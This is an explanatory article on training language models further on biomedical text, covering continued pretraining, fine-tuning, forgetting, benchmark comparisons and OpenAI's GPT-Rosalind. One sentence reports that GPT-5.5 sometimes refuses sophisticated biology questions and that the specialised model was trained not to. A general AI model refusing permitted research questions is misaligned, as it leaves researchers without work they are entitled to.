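# Fine-tuning language models on biology and other specialist text: gains, losses and keeping up with new literature

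## What does it mean to train a language model further on biology?

Domain adaptation means further training a general language model on text from one field. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a mixture of web pages, books, encyclopaedia articles and computer code, and it learns some biology because some of that text is about biology. A research group that wants more, such as a model that extracts drug interactions from papers or answers questions about gene function, can continue the training on a domain corpus, a large body of text from the field. For biology, the corpus usually comes from PubMed, the United States National Library of Medicine's database of article references and abstracts, and PubMed Central, its archive of full papers.

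Biomedicine became the main testing ground for the method because it has a lot of public text and many existing tests. The extra training generally makes a model better at biomedical tasks, but it can weaken abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model's knowledge also starts to go out of date as soon as new papers come out.

### Tokens, weights and loss

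A language model cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, taken from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 30,000 entries in BERT, an influential model that Google released in 2018, and about 50,000 in RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of 2019. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that its calculations multiply and add. BERT has millions of weights, and current large models have billions. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. After "insulin lowers blood", a well-trained model gives most of the probability to "glucose" and "sugar" and almost none to "orange". Nobody has to label the text for this training, since the token that comes next is the right answer. Ruan, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call this self-supervised learning in their survey *Large language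 models for bioinformatics*.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where log is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all n tokens. Only the probability that the model gave to the correct token enters the formula. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −log 0.25 = 1.39. If it was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and certainty would bring it to zero. A text of two tokens, one predicted at 0.25 and the other at 0.5, has the average loss, 1.04. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and it is easier to picture. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind choice among four equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

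Training goes through the text in batches. For each batch a computer calculates the loss and then its slope with respect to every weight, that is, how much L would change if that weight moved a little. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. When the batch consists of biomedical papers, the step lowers the loss on biomedical papers. The rule contains no term for whatever else the same weights do.

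This recipe applies to any string of symbols. In biology, text models are trained on papers, abstracts and clinical notes, while sequence models are trained on the molecules themselves, written as letters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the twenty standard kinds as one letter, so one of the two chains of human insulin begins FVNQHLCGSH. DNA needs only four letters. Ruan and colleagues group both types as bioinformatics language models, but they learn different things. A text model can reproduce what researchers have written about insulin, while a protein model can estimate which changes to the chain look plausible, even if its training data contains no text about diabetes. Their losses also can't be compared directly, because guessing uniformly among twenty amino acids gives a perplexity of 20, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 text tokens gives a perplexity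 of 50,000.

### The stages of specialisation

A general model usually becomes a specialist in up to three stages, each using different data. In continued pretraining (CPT), also called continual or domain-adaptive pretraining, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on raw text from a domain corpus of billions of tokens. This shifts its probabilities towards the terms, facts and phrasing of the field. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports that current clinical models learn the phrasing quickly and the facts more slowly. After CPT alone, a model does little more than continue text. Given an exam question, it may produce another exam question, because exam questions often appear in lists.

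Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on thousands or millions of prompts, each paired with a good answer written by people or a stronger model. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but developers usually count only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to produce similar answers to similar prompts. SFT mostly changes how the model responds and which task it infers from a prompt.

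Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on scores instead of example answers. The model writes several answers to a question, which are graded by a checking program, by a second model or against a list of criteria. Suppose it writes four answers to a question about a drug interaction, and the checker gives 1 to the one correct answer and 0 to the other three. The average score is 0.25. A common form of the update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer with a weight of 0.75 (its score minus the average) and lowers the probability of the tokens in each wrong answer with a weight of 0.25. RL adds hardly any new text about the field. It makes the model more likely to give the better of the answers it can already produce.

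The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this sequence for medicine, in which CPT adds knowledge and SFT provides a "cold-start", giving RL a reasonable model to refine. *MDAgent2* (2026) applies the same order to molecular dynamics, the simulation of how atoms move. Its developers first ran CPT on a corpus about the subject, mixed with general text to preserve the model's ordinary command of language. They then ran SFT on question-and-answer pairs, general examples and a small set of simulation code, and trained the resulting eight-billion-weight model with RL.

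*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues against an SFT stage before RL, because SFT narrows the range of answers a model tries during RL and adds another stage to tune. Its method, OnePO, goes straight to RL. With 20,000 training samples, OnePO scored 67.2 on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers in health conversations, which was 2.7 points above SFT followed by RL and 7.4 points above plain RL. OnePO still learns from a teacher's outputs and discards them only once the model in training can do better. It therefore moves imitation into the RL stage, which is a smaller change than the label "RL-only" suggests.

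At any of the three stages, developers can train every weight in the model or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each chosen weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the shorter dimension of B and A) is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than one per cent as many. Training therefore needs far less memory, and developers can recover the original model by removing B and A.

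### An early demonstration

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, ran the experiment that many later papers cite as the starting point. They used RoBERTa, which is tiny by current standards and does not write text. It is trained to fill in the 15 per cent of tokens hidden in a passage, using the words on both sides. The losses below are therefore masked-word losses, which are not comparable with the next-token losses of a modern chatbot, though lower is still better.

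In "Don't Stop Pretraining" (2020), Gururangan and colleagues continued RoBERTa's training with a single pass over 2.68 million full-text biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens). They then measured the model's loss on unseen documents from biomedicine and four other sources.

| Held-out text | Loss before biomedical CPT | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| General text like RoBERTa's original corpus | 1.19 | 1.63 |
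| Computer science papers | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| News | 1.08 | 1.69 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 | 2.59 |

The model's average probability for the right word (a geometric mean) rose from 27 to 37 per cent on biomedical papers and fell from 30 to 20 per cent on general text. It stayed about the same on computer science papers, the texts in this set most similar to biomedical papers. The drop on general text means the model predicts such text less well, but separate tests are needed to show whether it lost particular facts or skills.

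The team also trained each version on two biomedical labelling tasks. In ChemProt, which has 4,169 labelled training examples, a model names the relation between a chemical and a protein in a sentence. The further training on biomedical text raised the score from 81.9 to 84.2. The other task, with about 18,000 examples, was to label the role of each sentence in the abstract of a clinical trial, and there the score barely moved, from 87.2 to 87.6. To check whether any extra text would have done as well, Gururangan and colleagues tested a RoBERTa that had continued its training on Amazon reviews. It scored 79.4 and 86.9, below the untouched model on both tasks, so the gain came from the biomedical content.

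The benefit of further training also seems to depend on how different the new text is from the original training text. RoBERTa's corpus already included news, and further training on news articles raised its loss from 1.08 to 1.16. Loss fell clearly on biomedical and computer science papers, which shared much less vocabulary with that corpus. Training for a hundred passes on only the task's own unlabelled text takes less compute and also did surprisingly well, raising the score on ChemProt to 82.6 and on the clinical-trial task to 87.7. With both kinds of extra training, the scores were 84.4 and 87.8.

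### Starting from scratch or continuing

Gururangan and colleagues assumed that training should start from a general model. Gu, Tinn and colleagues at Microsoft Research disputed this the same year, in work published as *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021). They argued that in a field with plenty of text, a model does better if it is trained only on text from that field. On this basis they built PubMedBERT, a BERT-type model, using only text from PubMed.

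Gu and colleagues argue that earlier learning helps when text in the target field is scarce and the earlier text resembles it. Neither condition held in biomedicine, which had more than thirty million abstracts, very different from most general text. Vocabulary is a further problem. A model that continues from BERT keeps the vocabulary that Google drew from Wikipedia and a collection of books, which lacks many ordinary medical words. BERT splits naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e", and acetyltransferase, a type of enzyme, into seven pieces. The model must then use some of its capacity to assemble terms from fragments that carry no biomedical meaning, whereas PubMedBERT has both words as single tokens. Gu and colleagues also argue that because training moves the weights in small steps from wherever they start, a bad start may leave traces that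 no amount of further training removes. On thirteen biomedical datasets, they reported substantial gains over models that continued from general ones.

The argument has held up in part. *The word and the way* (He, Frei and Schmitt, 2026) compares three German medical models trained on the same 13.5 gigabytes of text, about half of it machine-translated from English. One continued from GeistBERT, a general German model, one started from scratch with GeistBERT's vocabulary, and one started from scratch with a new medical vocabulary. The continued model started far ahead, with a perplexity of 12.64 on medical text against roughly 57,000 for the other two, which is about what random guessing over a vocabulary of 52,000 would give. By the middle of training, all three had settled between 2 and 4.

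On actual tasks, the ranking varied. For finding diagnoses, treatments and medications in hospital discharge summaries, the model with the medical vocabulary scored 84.74 and the continued one 81.87. On oncology guidelines the continued model led with 77.69 against 77.00, but each figure comes from a single best run, so a gap this small doesn't mean much. The large difference came in assigning disease codes to summaries of animal experiments, where the scratch model with the old vocabulary scored 89.22 and the continued one only 76.03, worse than GeistBERT without any medical training (80.74). He and colleagues suspect that what remained of the general training interfered, a worry Gu and colleagues had raised.

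For large models that write text, however, developers have largely settled on CPT. *MedLLM* (2026) calls it the dominant way to build a medical model, citing PMC-LLaMA, which continued from Meta's LLaMA on 4.8 million papers, and Meditron, which continued from Llama 2 on 48.1 billion tokens of articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines. The main reason is the amount of text a large model needs. Meta reported training Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, some forty times Meditron's corpus. Gu and colleagues favor training from scratch when a field has abundant text, but even biomedicine has too little to meet that condition for a large model.

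The skills expected of these models have changed too. PubMedBERT had to label things in sentences, which it could learn from PubMed alone. A model that must hold a conversation, follow instructions, reason through a case and write code needs text that biology journals do not contain, so some developers start from models that can already converse. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes German medical models made by further training instruction-following versions of the general models Qwen and Mistral, with up to 24 billion weights.

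Continuing from an existing model also costs less than training from scratch, even for small models. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes two French examples. One group trained DrBERT from scratch on seven gigabytes of medical text, while another continued training a general French model on a smaller corpus and got competitive results at a fraction of the cost. The drawback of continuing is that the model usually keeps its original vocabulary.

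### How fast the literature grows

The large supply of text that Gu and colleagues relied on has kept growing. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics* lists 1,567,478 new citations in fiscal year 2023, the latest year in the table, or about 4,300 a day, which brought the total to 36,555,430. Annual additions were 1.33 million in 2018 and peaked at 1.73 million in 2021. The library also releases a complete set of data files each year. The current set has 1,334 files, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026). Each file holds up to 30,000 records, according to *Notes on the data quality of bibliographic records from the MEDLINE database*, so the total is at most about 40 million. A March 2026 journal article, *Is it worth publishing Open Access?*, puts the total at over 39 million.

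The papers in Gururangan and colleagues' corpus averaged about 2,800 tokens each. At that length, the records added to PubMed in 2023 would total roughly 4.4 billion tokens, more than half the size of that corpus. Real corpora grow more slowly, because PubMed holds only abstracts and copyright keeps many full papers out of reach. A model's training data contains nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so a year past that date the model lacks about a million and a half records.

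## How much does a model gain from reading biomedical text?

In the RoBERTa experiment in "Don't Stop Pretraining", loss fell clearly and the score on one of two labelling tasks rose by about two points. People now expect a medical model to answer exam questions correctly and write useful replies to doctors and patients. A lower loss guarantees neither, and training on biomedical text mostly brings small gains on tests of these abilities. Models also learn the style of medical writing sooner than its facts, and recent general models seem to have less to gain than older ones.

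### Eight models on German medical text

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, a November 2026 study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tracks the gains step by step. The team used eight models from Alibaba's open Qwen family that could already follow instructions. Four were Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights) and four were Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion). The team trained each model once on 7.3 million German medical web documents, about 9.5 billion tokens.

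During each training run, the team saved 18 checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) and blended each one with the original model's weights to preserve its ability to follow instructions, a technique called model merging. The scores below are for these merged models unless the text says otherwise. The models answered multiple-choice questions from German versions of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and the medical parts of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They also wrote free answers to 216 medical prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared each answer with the original model's and chose a winner or a tie. The team turned these verdicts into a score on which 0.5 means the two models are equally good.

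To compare how fast the two kinds of score rose, the team fitted each series with a curve that climbs quickly and then flattens:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of tokens read, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level the curve approaches and τ sets how slowly it gets there. A model has made 90 per cent of its eventual gain when e^(−x/τ) = 0.1, which happens at x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. The median of this value across models was 1.7 billion tokens for the judged answers and 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy. A model with these two values would, after 1.7 billion tokens, have made 90 per cent of its gain in judged quality but only two thirds of its gain in accuracy.

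The two medians make the difference in speed look more certain than it is. Two of the eight multiple-choice curves barely moved relative to their noise, leaving six models to compare, and the judged answers levelled off first in five of those. The median gap was 1.5 billion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 3.9 billion. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in the same direction, gave p = 0.06. With six pairs, p cannot fall below 0.03 even if all six differences go the same way, so the experiment could hardly have given a much stronger result.

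GPT-5-mini also graded every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factuality kept rising to the end of training and closely followed the multiple-choice curves. Because these grades are limited by the judge's own knowledge, the study also measured how much the frequency of each token in a model's answers changed, which requires no judge. This shift was 90 per cent complete after a median of 1.9 billion tokens, close to the figure for judged quality. A model whose training stops early may therefore write in the style of German medical text without having gained much medical knowledge.

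The Fraunhofer team also used HealthBench, an OpenAI test with grading criteria written by physicians. Its German subset had only 180 prompts, 151 of them machine-translated. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, and Qwen3 0.6B rose from about 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.05. No other model scored above its original version, and the three larger Qwen3 models scored below theirs. The two models that improved also had the clearest gains on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that HealthBench scores depend more on facts than on style.

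### Comparison with the next larger model

A hospital choosing a model may care more about whether a small model can replace a bigger one than about how much the small one has improved. The Fraunhofer team therefore compared each adapted model with the next larger general model in its family. Adaptation raised Qwen2.5 7B's score against the 14B version on judged answers from 0.26 to 0.46, close to parity. The smaller models stayed well behind. Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.07 to 0.16 against the 7B model, and Qwen3 4B rose from 0.19 to 0.30 against the 8B.

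On multiple-choice questions, the adapted Qwen3 4B and 8B reached more than 92.5 per cent of the accuracy of their larger counterparts, and the 0.6B and 1.7B models reached about 85 per cent. The larger models had not received the German medical training, so these figures help in choosing between a small adapted model and a larger unadapted one, but they don't isolate the effect of the training. A judge that is easily swayed by medical style may also overrate the adapted model.

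Larger models take much more computing to adapt. Training Qwen2.5 7B took about 31 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, while the 0.5B model took less than four hours. The team's figures for gain per unit of computing imply that the smallest model gained about 13 points on judged answers and the 7B model about 20, with twenty times the computing. Qwen3 8B scored slightly lower on judged answers after training than before.

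The team then tested whether general abilities had suffered, using German versions of five general benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems, and the other four cover broad knowledge, science questions and everyday inference. The table leaves out Qwen2.5 3B because the printed average for its original version does not match its five scores.

| Model | Maths, original | Maths, after CPT | Maths, CPT plus merging | Average of five, original | Average, CPT plus merging |
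|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

Medical reading alone lowered the maths score in six of these seven models, by as much as 13 points in Qwen3 4B. Merging restored most of the lost points, and the team concluded that its finished models showed no catastrophic forgetting. The averages support this, but some of the maths scores are odd. Medical web pages are unlikely to teach arithmetic, yet Qwen2.5 7B gained almost 18 points, and the merged Qwen3 1.7B beat both of the models it was made from. Better German, or answers in a format the scoring program accepts,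 could explain part of this. All five benchmarks were in German, the language the models had just been reading, so they don't measure whether the models lost anything in English.

### Medical models against the models they came from

The Fraunhofer team compared every model with its own original, but developers of medical models have not always done so. In 2023 and 2024, the release of a new open general model usually led to a medical version, with a claim that it did better on medical tests. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) checked these claims by comparing each medical model with the exact general model its developers had started from. The figures here come from an extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025). The medical models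 it covers, such as Meditron, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, are now old, as are the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B models they were built on. Its results for those models are therefore of historical interest, but the method still applies to any new one.

Jeong and colleagues took two precautions when comparing the models. First, they chose a prompt separately for each model and test, because small changes in wording or layout can change a model's score, and the layout that suits one model rarely suits another. They tried eleven layouts with ten sets of worked examples, 110 combinations in all, and kept the one that scored best on separate validation questions. Second, they checked whether differences in accuracy were statistically significant. They drew a new test of the same size at random from the questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models.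 After repeating this 10,000 times, they counted a win for the medical model only if the middle 95 per cent of the differences lay above zero.

The table shows the outcomes for the medical models as percentages of all model-test pairs. "Knowledge" covers exam questions and questions about research abstracts, and "notes" covers questions about clinical notes.

| Setting | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
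| Knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Notes, no worked examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Notes, three worked examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Knowledge, after SFT on the test's training questions | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Notes, after SFT on the test's training questions | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

On the knowledge questions without SFT, only two of the seven medical models won more often than they lost when the prompt contained worked examples, and only two did when it didn't. BioMistral was the only one to do so in both cases, but its absolute scores were low. Two medical models that also took images did no better than the models they were adapted from.

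The usual way of comparing models would have given the opposite impression. Jeong and colleagues tuned the prompt for the medical model alone, gave the same prompt to the general model and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. The medical models' share of wins on knowledge questions with no worked examples then rose from 9.0 to 74.2 per cent. The choice of prompt alone could reverse a result. Clinical-Camel, a medical version of Llama 2, won none of its knowledge tests with three worked examples and lost 36.4 per cent when each model had its own best prompt. When both models used Clinical-Camel's best prompt, it won 54.5 per cent and lost none. On one test, apart from the worked examples, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in the characters around the words "Question" and "Answer". Of the nine releases whose evaluations the team reviewed, six had compared the medical model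 with its original, and none had tested for significance.

Two models can tie in this scheme even if one is better. One of the tests has 500 questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of them, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in their scores is roughly four points either way, so a true gain of two points would usually count as a tie. Small gains were easier to see after SFT with LoRA on each test's training questions. The medical models then beat their originals on the knowledge tests by an average of 1.6 points and never did significantly worse. Their earlier training on biomedical text had given them a slightly better starting point for exam questions, but not for questions about clinical notes.

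Some of the losses evidently came from medical models that had kept their knowledge but become worse at giving an answer in the expected form. Jeong and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it named more than one option or repeated the whole list. When they restricted the models to outputting only the letter of an option, the share of losses on knowledge questions without worked examples fell from 34.8 to 14.6 per cent, and wins rose to 16.9 per cent.

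Clinical-Camel and another medical version of Llama 2 beat the Llama 2 model they started from in 87.5 and 75 per cent, respectively, of tests on clinical notes without worked examples. The base model had no training in following instructions, whereas the medical models' training data included conversations and question-and-answer sets. Jeong and colleagues therefore warn that the improvement may be overestimated, because the base model may have failed to give usable answers.

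### Why the gains shrink

The simplest explanation is that the general model was already trained on the material. Almost all the medical models in the comparison learned mainly from PubMed. Jeong and colleagues point out that collections commonly used to train general models, such as the Pile and S2ORC, often include PubMed text. Three of the medical models were trained on papers from S2ORC itself.

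A model learns little from rereading text it already predicts well. For each token, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. The slope is −0.75 when p is 0.25, but only −0.1 when p is 0.9. If a model has already learned the common phrasing and facts of PubMed abstracts, most of their tokens therefore produce only small updates, and the model mainly has rare facts left to learn, each of which appears in a few documents.

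If this is right, newer general models should gain less, and some evidence suggests they do. After SFT on knowledge questions, the two sizes of OpenBioLLM, built on Llama 3, won 50 and 25 per cent of their tests, while the two sizes of Meditron, built on the older Llama 2, won 75 per cent each. Jeong and colleagues noted this pattern, but it rests on few models, and Clinical-Camel, also built on Llama 2, won none of its tests after SFT. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed its training data, so the choice of text could also explain the pattern.

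The two Qwen generations make a cleaner comparison because the Fraunhofer team trained both on the same corpus. GPT-5-mini's grades changed much less during training for the Qwen3 models than for the Qwen2.5 models, which the team attributes to Qwen3 having less room to improve. The exception is Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest and weakest of its generation, which had one of the clearest gains of all eight models.

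Qwen3 may have gained less than the earlier generation because its original training data already included more German medical text, or because it was already better at German. It is hard to tell which from the smaller gain alone, and Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data.

### Small, local and non-English models

If this explanation is right, gains should persist in small models, which cannot retain everything they are trained on, and in languages that make up little of the general training text. A hospital may also want a small model to run on its own machines, which keeps patient records on site. That is a reason to choose a small open model, but not necessarily to train it further, since an unadapted model runs on the same machines.

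Gains did not vary consistently with model size. In the German study, the 7B model had the largest relative gain in multiple-choice accuracy in one generation and the 0.6B model had the largest in the other, while Qwen2.5 0.5B ended slightly below its original. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* also describes a 2025 experiment by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. The specialised models beat the general ones at every size for a given computing budget, and the advantage grew with size, although the researchers had expected larger models to benefit less. They measured perplexity on multiple-choice questions, which can improve without the model choosing more correct answers. Together, the two experiments suggest that a gap in what a model has read matters more than how many weights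 it has.

The practical alternative to adapting a small model is often to wait for the next general one. The Fraunhofer team's HealthBench scores allow a rough comparison. Training on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from about 0.155 to 0.18, while the unadapted Qwen3 8B, only slightly larger and one generation newer, scored about 0.30. Qwen3 8B also averaged 66.1 on the five general German benchmarks, against 63.5 for the adapted and merged Qwen2.5 7B. HealthBench scores on 180 mostly translated prompts are noisy, and the team advises against using them alone to measure clinical ability, but the newer model's lead over the adapted one is about five times the gain from adaptation.

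Adaptation can still be worthwhile when the newest small model is weak in the language or when the task is narrow, such as the labelling tasks that Gururangan and colleagues used. Even then, the Fraunhofer team describes the gain in factual knowledge as modest. It says that most of the improvement in style comes within two to three billion tokens, and that teams seeking to improve factual knowledge must train for longer and should not rely on CPT alone.

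### OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has published scores for GPT-Rosalind, a frontier model specialised for research in biology and drug discovery, beside those of the general model it came from. GPT-Rosalind launched in April 2026, and only organisations that OpenAI has approved can use it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the first version beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a test of laboratory and literature skills. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, it scored 0.751 against 0.732 for GPT-5.4, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports.

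OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, gives more detail on the second version but very little on its training. OpenAI trained it "incrementally" from GPT-5.5, on data related to useful life-science abilities. The card does not specify how much data there was or whether it consisted of papers, worked answers or scored attempts, so it is unclear how much of the margin came from reading. OpenAI also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, as GPT-5.5 sometimes does. If GPT-5.5 refused any test questions, that would have lowered its scores, and the card does not explain how OpenAI counted refusals.

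The scores in the table below are percentages. GPT-5.5 Pro is the general model, run with about ten times as much computing per answer.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1 | 27.5 | not given |
| Genomics data analysis | 20.4 | 21.6 | not given |
| Life-science research tasks | 58.8 | 63.4 | not given |
| Effects of changes to lab protocols | 55.8 | 63.2 | not given |
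| Fixing errors in published protocols | 37.3 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 44.1 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| Biosecurity-related knowledge | 78.3 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 53.7 | 51.2 | 55.3 |
| Picking the protein that binds its target | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Designing DNA that binds a given protein | 13.8 | 13.6 | 16.5 |

OpenAI designed the first four tests around the work it wanted the model to do, and the specialised model scored 1.2 to 7.4 points higher on each. On the other six, which OpenAI uses to judge the risk of misuse, it scored higher on three and lower on three. OpenAI counts only the virology result as a decline. The difference on published protocols is about one question out of 108.

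The largest margin in the table, 9.2 points, was on laboratory protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. A general model is least likely to have read the answers to these. Among the first four tests, the margins are narrowest in genomics and medicinal chemistry, where both models fail most tasks. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Pro's score on six tests, and it matched or beat the specialised model on four of them, so for some questions more computing per answer helps about as much as specialisation.

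Specialisation did make some answers shorter. On the genomics test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used 31 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, advertises a 53.7 per cent increase in "performance per token" on the same test. Dividing each model's score by its average number of output tokens reproduces that figure exactly. Most of the increase comes from the shorter answers, since accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, or about 6 per cent of GPT-5.5's score.

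These margins are for the June 2026 version. OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October, so the company evidently still considers a specialised model worth training.

### General models that design proteins

Less than four weeks later, on 24 November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes general models that design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Protein design usually relies on specialised models trained on molecular sequences and structures. In one laboratory experiment, the GPT-6 models designed small proteins to attach to a chosen target, and in another they wrote new amino-acid sequences for given three-dimensional shapes. The laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

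This result does not make specialised training unnecessary, because specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose the candidates for the laboratory. But a general model can now do part of a biological task by writing code and using specialised tools, without first being fine-tuned on biology.

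## Do the gains hold for unfamiliar biology?

The tests described so far mostly cover material that could have been in a model's training data. Biologists often need predictions about less familiar cases, such as a mutation in a little-known pathway (a chain of molecules that pass a signal along) or a protein from a newly sequenced species. Researchers therefore separate in-domain test cases, which resemble the training data, from out-of-domain cases, which come from a different pathway, disease, species or cell type. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually improves scores on both, but out-of-domain scores rise less and can start to fall while in-domain scores are still rising.

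### Why unfamiliar cases are a hard test

Unlike a new algebra problem, a new disease may not follow the same rules as earlier ones. Drugs that block the protein BRAF shrink many melanomas that carry a particular BRAF mutation, but on their own they do little against bowel cancers with the same mutation, because those cells restart the growth signal through another protein, EGFR. A model that had learned from melanoma that these drugs shrink tumours with the mutation would be wrong about bowel cancer, however well it scored on melanoma.

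A model can also score well without learning the mechanism. In a perturbation experiment, researchers treat cells with a drug or switch off a gene, then measure which genes become more or less active. Some genes respond to many treatments, so a model can get many answers right by predicting each gene's usual behaviour and ignoring the treatment. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) reports that current methods based on language models rely on these tendencies and fail to capture the effects of specific treatments.

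### More than 100 models and three tasks

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how each stage of training affects performance on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The Harvard team, advised by three Google researchers, trained more than 100 models, most of them built on Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion weights. They repeated some experiments with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model.

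Language models are poor at reading raw molecular data on their own, so the team joined each one to a model already trained on molecules: Evo 2 for DNA, TranscriptFormer for gene activity in single cells, and ESM-3 for proteins. The molecular model turns its input into lists of numbers. A small trainable layer converts these into the form the language model uses for its own tokens, and they enter it alongside the words of the question. Training adjusts this layer and the language model's LoRA weights but leaves the molecular model frozen. Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) had earlier joined a DNA model to a language model in *BioReason*, which is also the source of the DNA task.

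In that task, the model receives a stretch of DNA with and without a mutation, plus a description of the pathway involved, and names the resulting disease. One question describes a pathway containing the gene SOD1, and the answer is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The dataset has 1,449 examples from 298 pathway networks, and the out-of-domain questions use networks absent from training. However, the networks lead to only 37 diseases, so the answer to a question about a new network can still be a disease the model saw in training.

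In the RNA task, the model is given a disease and a cell type and picks the best drug target from five genes. The training and in-domain questions cover four diseases, and the out-of-domain questions cover hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. In the protein task, the model lists a protein's functions using a standard catalogue called the Gene Ontology, and the out-of-domain proteins come from two species excluded from training. The score is an F score, which combines the share of listed functions that are correct with the share of true functions that the model found.

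### What supervised fine-tuning does

For SFT, the team varied the number of passes over the training examples from 1 to 32. The table gives the best scores as percentages, with the number of passes that produced them in brackets. The table's figures, and others here unless noted, come from the paper's detailed tables, which differ in places from its running text.

| Task and model size | Best in-domain | Out-of-domain, untrained | Best out-of-domain | Out-of-domain after 32 passes |
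|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 1.7B | 90.7 (16) | 57.6 | 73.6 (4) | 68.7 |
| DNA, 4B | 89.0 (4) | 58.2 | 75.5 (4) | 71.0 |
| RNA, 1.7B | 87.5 (4 and 16) | 19.5 | 56.8 (8) | 54.1 |
| RNA, 4B | 91.1 (16) | 20.2 | 62.7 (8) | 56.9 |
| Protein, 1.7B | 36.8 (8) | 9.5 | 27.8 (4) | 23.3 |
| Protein, 4B | 38.2 (8) | 10.8 | 36.4 (2) | 29.1 |

The smaller DNA model shows the pattern most clearly. Its in-domain accuracy rose from 72 per cent after one pass to 91 after sixteen (the running text gives 68 and 90), while its out-of-domain accuracy peaked after four passes and then fell five points. Fesser and colleagues call this over-specialisation, meaning that the model keeps improving on the cases it trains on but gets worse on others.

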